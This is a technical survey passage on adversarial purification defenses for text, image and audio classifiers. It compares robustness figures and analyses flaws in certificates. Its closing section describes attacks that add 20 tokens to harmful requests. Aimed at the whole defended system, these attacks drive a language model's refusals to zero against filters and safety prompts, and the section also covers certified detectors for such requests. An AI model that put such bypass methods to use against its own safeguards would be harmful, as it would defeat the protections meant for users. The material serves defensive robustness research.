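The paper illustrates the purifier's effect on an attacked text with a film review that begins "I have the good common logical sense to know that oil". The undefended classifier rated the original review 93.2% likely to be positive. TextFooler lowered that to 38.3% with a few changes, such as replacing "revolves" with "spins" and "know" with "realize".

Against the purified system, TextFooler replaced many more words and produced phrases such as "oils can not last endless". The system still rated the review 80.1% positive. Li and colleagues show four of the refilled copies, which scored between 76.2% and 81.4%. Only one restored "forever" where the attack had put "endless", and all four kept the attack's substitutions of "oils" for "oil" and "amateur" for "avid". BERT also introduced new errors, changing "powerboards" to "skateboards" in one copy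 and "power skateboards" in another.

The purifier did not remove the attack from this review. Random masking covers only some of the swapped words, and BERT has to fill the blanks from a context full of other swapped words. The prediction more likely stayed correct because the classifier had learned to read damaged text, and because the attacker had to change the average prediction across ten different versions. The defense was still useful because it forced the attacker to garble the review badly enough for a person to notice. But Li and colleagues chose this example from the cases where the defense worked, so we can't infer from it how often this happens with other texts.

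### MaskPure: a separate refiller and a vote

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) suspected that training one model both to refill masked words and to classify text makes it worse at each. They used an existing BERT classifier unchanged and tuned a second BERT to fill blanks in texts from the same dataset. Their system, which uses no adversarial training, makes 11 copies of the input text, masks 30% of the words in each, refills them and classifies the results.

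They also tried replacing the average with a vote. In their worked example, five copies give the first of two labels scores of 0.9, 0.76, 1, 0.81 and 0.16, which average 0.726. Four of the five copies favor the first label, so a majority vote gives it a score of 0.8. A third rule gives 1 to the winning label and 0 to the other.

Suppose the attacker finds a synonym that lowers the second copy's score from 0.76 to 0.60. The average falls to 0.694, so the attacker can see that the synonym helps. Because the vote is still four to one, the output stays the same under both voting rules. Under the third rule, the score changes only when the label does, which gives TextFooler almost no information for ranking words.

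The next table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 items from AG's News. DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words. Clean accuracy was about 96% in every case.

| Reported score | TextFooler, $K=12$ | TextFooler, $K=50$ | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 29.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| MaskPure, average | 63.9 | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| MaskPure, share of votes | 76.3 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| MaskPure, winner only | 85.8 | 84.0 | 87.8 |

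The last two rules produce the same label from the same votes, so their gap of nearly 15 points at $K=50$ must come from what the attacker can see, not from better cleaning. Gietz and Kalita call for attacks that can cope with voting. Many real services do hide their scores, but voting still reveals the final label, which is all some attacks need.

The rows with averaging allow a fairer comparison with Li and colleagues. MaskPure's 63.9% at $K=12$ is close to their 61.5%, but its 53.5% at $K=50$ is well above their 34.9%, so the separate refiller may be a real improvement. On 100 IMDB reviews, MaskPure with the winner-only rule scored 82% at $K=12$ and 64% at $K=50$. With averaging, it scored 73% at $K=12$, below the 81.5% that Li and colleagues reported on their larger test set.

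### A certificate from random masking

MaskPure also offers certified robustness, based on an earlier defense called RanMASK. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) train a classifier on masked texts. They then mask random words in many copies of the input, classify each copy with the blanks still in it, and take a vote. On AG's News they mask 90% of the words, which works because a few remaining words often reveal the topic. With RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, RanMASK scored 55.1% under TextFooler with voting and 42.7% with averaging, compared with 15.8% for the undefended model. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports only 19.8% for RanMASK under another attack, MAYA.

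The certificate applies to any replacement of up to $d$ words, whatever the attacker's list of synonyms. Suppose a text has $h$ words and each copy keeps $k$ of them, chosen at random. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that a masked copy of text $x$ gets label $c$. For any altered text $x'$,

$$p_c(x)-p_c(x')\le\beta\Delta,\qquad \Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

$\Delta$ is the probability that at least one changed word stays visible. $\beta$ is the probability that a copy of the original gets label $c$ when at least one of those positions is visible. A copy that hides every changed word looks the same before and after the attack, so only the other copies can change their votes. The label is safe if

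$$p_c(x)-\beta\Delta>\tfrac12$$

The left side is the share of copies in which every changed word is hidden and the label is correct. These copies must form a majority on their own. Any single word is hidden in a share of copies equal to the masking rate, so certifying even one changed word requires a rate above about one half.

MaskPure's attack tests used 30% masking, which leaves a single changed word visible in 70% of copies, so no certificate is possible. Gietz and Kalita calculated certificates at masking rates from 10% to 70%, and their table lists a median of one certified word at 10%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The inequality rules out certifying even one word at the first three rates, and 50% is borderline at best. RanMASK's table has the same problem, listing two certified words at 60% masking even though both would be hidden in only about 36% of copies.

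The probable cause is an error in Zeng and colleagues' published procedure, which raises $d$ until the test fails and then returns the value that failed. If the published results come from that procedure, every certificate is one word too large. RanMASK's best result on AG's News would then cover four changed words in at least half the texts, not five, and MaskPure would certify one word at 60% or 70% masking and none at 30%. Zeng and colleagues also estimate $\beta$ from random word positions, while an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

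Others have applied the idea to larger models and new tasks. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) uses the same large language model to fill in the masked words and then classify the text. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

### Rewriting the text, or cleaning the model's internal representation

A defender can also train a model to undo attacks, rather than masking random words. Gupta, Blum and colleagues did this in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) with ATINTER, which puts the text-to-text model T5 in front of an unchanged classifier. They trained T5 to turn texts altered by TextFooler, including texts from partway through an attack, back into the originals, and to leave clean texts alone. The share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG's News, but only from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2,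 a set of short film-review excerpts.

ATINTER's effectiveness depends partly on the attack it was trained on. Against BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT, accuracy on SST-2 rose only from 33.9% to 34.2%. It transfers better between classifiers. A version trained to protect BERT on SST-2 raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 5.0% to 25.1% without retraining. Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks on the rewriter itself and advise users to check for them.

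A large language model can rewrite text without special training. *Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and reported 81.3% accuracy on AG's News after TextFooler attacks with $K=50$. However, its main prompt includes the correct label, which a real defender would not know. Without the label, accuracy was 78%. A plain request to paraphrase gave 52.7%, which is the best guide to practical use because that prompt contains no hint about the label or the attack. None of these figures is comparable with those for masking, because GPT-3.5 cleaned texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier, and TextFooler never searched for attacks against the system with GPT-3.5 in place.

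*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian noise again, this time on the vectors that BERT's encoder produces from text. It places a small diffusion layer between the encoder and the final classifier. The layer adds a little noise to ten copies of the vectors, denoises them in five steps and averages them. This takes about six times the computation of plain BERT, but less than RanMASK with the same number of copies, because the encoder runs only once. DiffuseDef was one of only three diffusion-style defenses for text classifiers that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) included in their survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*.

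Under the TextFooler attack, DiffuseDef raised the robust accuracy of a classifier trained with FreeLB++ from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG's News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB. Removing the averaging lowered accuracy on AG's News to 64.2%, and removing the denoising lowered it to 57.1%. White-box attacks were more effective. SemAttack, which optimizes changes to the word embeddings, reduced DiffuseDef's accuracy to 68.1% on AG's News and 28.2% on IMDB.

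## Re-tests by attackers who know about the purifier, 2023 to 2026

DiffPure's robustness on images fell sharply when researchers repeated its tests with better gradients. This casts doubt on AudioPure too, because Wu and colleagues computed gradients for its tests the same way Nie and colleagues had for DiffPure's. Researchers have done less of this kind of testing on text purifiers.

### Better attacks on image purifiers

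Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with gradients from the adjoint method, which saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead attacked the full purifier with approximate gradients from a shortened version. The shortened version removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation through it fits in memory. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) with expectation over transformation (EOT), DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened purifier.

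Adjoint gradients also gave a misleading result for SODEF, a defense that doesn't use a diffusion model. The classifier alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but with direct gradients it was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, the attack Nie and colleagues had used, almost 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT and direct gradients through the whole defense, or the shortened purifier when memory runs out.

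*DiffAttack* reached almost the same figure with a different method. It saves the intermediate images from a purification run, then recomputes one step at a time while working backward, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. It also adds a second objective to the attack, pushing each partly denoised image away from the noised image at the same step. This provides a useful signal midway through a long run, where the gradient from the final label may have faded.

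DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. On both datasets, DiffPure then scored well below the adversarially trained networks it had originally beaten.

*DiffBreak*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, includes an attack with no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and uses a perceptual similarity measure to keep the image looking much the same. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran it on CIFAR-10 and found 0% robust accuracy for two standard purifiers, one a version of DiffPure. This result isn't directly comparable with the 47% in the earlier re-tests because the attacker works under a different limit.

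Wesego and Rooshenas also proposed a purifier that withstood the attack. TARO adjusts the image repeatedly, moving it toward a target built from the diffusion model's estimates at different noise levels. With two levels, the target is

$$u_\gamma=u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

Here $u_c$ is the model's estimate of the clean image from a heavily noised copy, and $u_f$ is its estimate from a lightly noised one. Heavy noise hides more of the attack but also more of the image, and $\gamma$ controls how much detail the purifier puts back. A version that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes kept 90.10% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, compared with 85.41% for AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers.

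The defense's own designers produced these figures, using only 64 images tested three times. Training the learned component also requires adversarial examples, so this version loses one advantage of purification, that the defender needn't assume a particular attack. In a separate test on 128 images, using AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimization, TARO kept 87.50% accuracy with the learned component and 71.09% without it.

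### What the image results imply for AudioPure

Results on image purifiers suggest that AudioPure's 84% accuracy on spoken digits may also be too high. AudioPure uses only three denoising steps, few enough for an attacker to backpropagate through all of them without the adjoint method or a shortened purifier. *DiffAttack* found that image purifiers with short diffusion runs were vulnerable, and attributed this to their gradients being easier to compute.

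The original gradients may have been better for AudioPure than for DiffPure, since a solver has fewer chances to accumulate errors over three steps. But the comparison with black-box attacks offers little reassurance. On DiffPure, the adjoint attack did about 12 points more damage than the best black-box attack that *DiffAttack* tested, and it still missed another 24 points. On AudioPure, the black-box attack FAKEBOB did slightly better than the shorter white-box attacks.

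Nobody appears to have published a re-test of AudioPure on speech commands that uses direct gradients. The closest substitute is a study of a different speech task.

### AudioPure in speaker verification

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) put AudioPure in front of a speaker-verification system, which decides whether two recordings are of the same person. They tested it on 4,000 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube videos. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the decision threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine speakers rejected, and lower is better.

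Bai and colleagues mainly used MI-FGSM, an attack similar to PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. Fifty steps against the unprotected verifier raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. They then passed the attacked recordings through AudioPure, with and without its denoising stage. With one purification step, the EER was 3.85% for full AudioPure and 4.05% for noising alone. With three steps, noising alone did better, at 5.95% compared with 7.00%. When they scaled the recordings as AudioPure does but added no noise, the EER stayed at 69.35%.

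Bai and colleagues conclude that the added noise provides most of the robustness. They therefore built PnP, a purifier that skips the denoising and uses a network trained to choose noise that helps the verifier. PnP-Gaussian adds this noise directly, while PnP-Diff mixes it in according to a diffusion schedule.

In the tests so far, the attacker ignored the purifier. Bai and colleagues next computed gradients through the purifier and the verifier together. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) in percent, with AudioPure using one step.

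| Defense | No attack | Attack on the verifier alone | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 69.35 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| Plain noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 20.60 |

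In the schedule that Wu and colleagues used, AudioPure's first step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the plain-noise defense is almost exactly AudioPure without the denoiser. The two defenses worked equally well against an attacker who ignored them, but an attacker who knew about them did four times as much damage to the plain-noise defense as to AudioPure. The denoiser therefore appears to be necessary only against the attacker who knows about the defense.

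The denoiser may protect the model, because the attacker has to find changes that survive both the noise and the network that removes it. Or it may only make the gradients harder to follow, in which case a better attack would get past it.

The sound quality measurements support the second explanation. On attacked recordings, AudioPure's output had a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.49 dB, compared with 12.42 dB for plain noise. A working denoiser should have raised this figure much more, so AudioPure seems to have left in nearly all the noise it added. A network that changed the sound so little probably didn't remove much of the attack.

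Bai and colleagues also trained a denoiser specifically for PnP-Diff. It did clean the sound, raising the ratio from 13.09 to 21.14 dB, but it made the system more vulnerable to the informed attacker, and the EER rose from 11.15% to 20.60%.

AudioPure's denoiser may have contributed so little because the test speech was unlike its training data. Bai and colleagues used a released checkpoint and don't state what it was trained on. If it was the spoken-digit model from the original experiments, it was not trained on recordings like those in VoxCeleb. In that case, the finding that most of the protection comes from the added noise may not hold for AudioPure on the kind of speech it was built for.

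The plain-noise result is also odd, because the recordings that produced the 41.60% EER produced only 2.40% when Bai and colleagues removed the noise, barely above the rate for unattacked speech. An attack that works through fresh random noise would usually also work without it. Perhaps the verifier relies on different features in noisy speech, or perhaps the attack and the test used the same random noise, so the attack was fitted to that one draw. If the noise was reused with plain noise but not with AudioPure, that could explain much of the gap between them.

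Bai and colleagues don't mention EOT. A useful next test would use EOT to attack a defense that only adds noise, then run the resulting recordings through the full AudioPure system. If they fooled it too, the denoiser's apparent protection would mostly come from the difficulty of getting useful gradients through it. The 10.40% comes from a single 50-step attack, and a stronger one could push it higher.

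### What a purifier-aware attack on text would need

TextFooler and BERT-Attack already partly adapt to a text purifier, because the scores that guide them come from the whole defended system. But both treat each score as exact, so a synonym can seem to help the attack just because of which words the purifier happened to mask.

The text equivalent of EOT is to send each candidate several times and average the scores. Li and colleagues' system already averages ten refilled copies per query, so five identical queries give the attacker an average over fifty copies. Five times TextFooler's usual number of queries for a film review would still be far below the number FAKEBOB could use on a one-second recording.

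Li and colleagues suspected that averaging over more than ten copies helps the attacker by smoothing the scores. If so, the defender can't prevent this by using fewer copies, because the attacker can also smooth the scores by repeating queries.

An attack aimed at the purifier would also favor words that the refiller is likely to keep. If BERT assigns a replacement a high probability in context, it may restore that word after the purifier masks it, and the word is less likely to make BERT change the ones around it. BERT-Attack does some of this already because it takes its candidates from BERT, though it doesn't check which words survive masking and refilling. Its use of BERT's candidates may explain why it did more damage than TextFooler to the purified system on AG's News, although the two were about equally effective against the undefended classifier at $K=12$.

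Existing tests count an attack as a success after a single unlucky refill, so they could understate robustness in this respect while overstating it in others. A fair test would run each final text many times and report how often it fools the system. Li and colleagues report no test with averaged scores or with words chosen to survive refilling, so their results show how the purifier holds up against standard attacks, but not against an attacker who plans around it.

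### Random masking in front of large language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026) with defenses meant to stop language models from answering harmful requests. Their attacker could add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each of 50 harmful requests. They used a list of stock refusal phrases to count how many requests the model still refused.

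Four of the defenses were deterministic, including a filter for unnatural text and a safety reminder in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues prepared the attack against an undefended Llama-3-8B and then switched on the defenses, the model refused at least 98% of requests with each of the four. When they gave the attacker full access and aimed the attack at the whole defended system, refusals fell to 0% with each defense. Across three models, the highest refusal rate under this second attack was 2% for any deterministic defense.

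Random masking seemed to do far better. This defense hides each token with 25% probability, and a text diffusion model fills them in, much as BERT does in Li and colleagues' purifier. Under the full-access attack, the three models still refused 80% to 88% of requests.

Chen and colleagues call these figures a loose upper bound because the randomness made the attack's search unreliable. They expect the true figures to be much lower, because 20 extra tokens can change what a request appears to mean.

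Another of their experiments supports this. With random masking, Vicuna-7B refused 30% of the time under a black-box attack that used longer, hand-written prompts, compared with 86% under the white-box attack. Without the defense, it refused 66% of the time on the same hand-written prompts, so masking made the model more vulnerable to them. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is again a warning sign, although the comparison is inexact because the hand-written prompts weren't limited to 20 added tokens.

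Since attacks could not settle the question, Chen and colleagues turned to certificates. They certified a detector that labels requests as harmful, not the language model's answers. Suppose the defense masks each token with probability $m$, and the detector flags a masked and refilled copy of the original request with probability $p_A$. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, the probability of a flag is still at least

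$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}\ge p_A-(1-m^d)$$

As in RanMASK's certificate, the guarantee covers only the copies in which every changed token is masked. With masking rate $m$ and $d$ changed tokens, the share of such copies is $m^d$, which shrinks quickly as $d$ grows. At 10% masking and two changed tokens it is 0.01, so even if the detector flagged every copy of the original, the guarantee would cover only 1% of copies after the attack.

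To get useful guarantees from such small numbers, Chen and colleagues' system treats a request as harmful if the probability of a flag is at least 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts but didn't check it on a separate set, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary use is unknown.

Their main certificates are for a variant that replaces tokens at random instead of masking them, then again applies the diffusion model. With a detector based on GPT-4o and 10% of tokens replaced, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. With a Llama-3-8B detector and 25% replaced, it covered an average of 6.41, but in an easier setting where the attacker could change only the request's tokens after the first ten and some padding after the request. Masking gave similar averages, 2.00 and 6.57. None of these certificates covers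 inserted or deleted tokens.

The figure of 2.02 is close to the useful maximum, since Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could change an average of only 2.12 tokens before a request might lose its harmful meaning. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. In a test that allowed changes anywhere, raising it to 10% reduced the average guarantee to zero for both masking and random replacement.

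A detector can use a tiny threshold if false alarms stay rare, but a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative can't, because its label must keep more than half of the probability.
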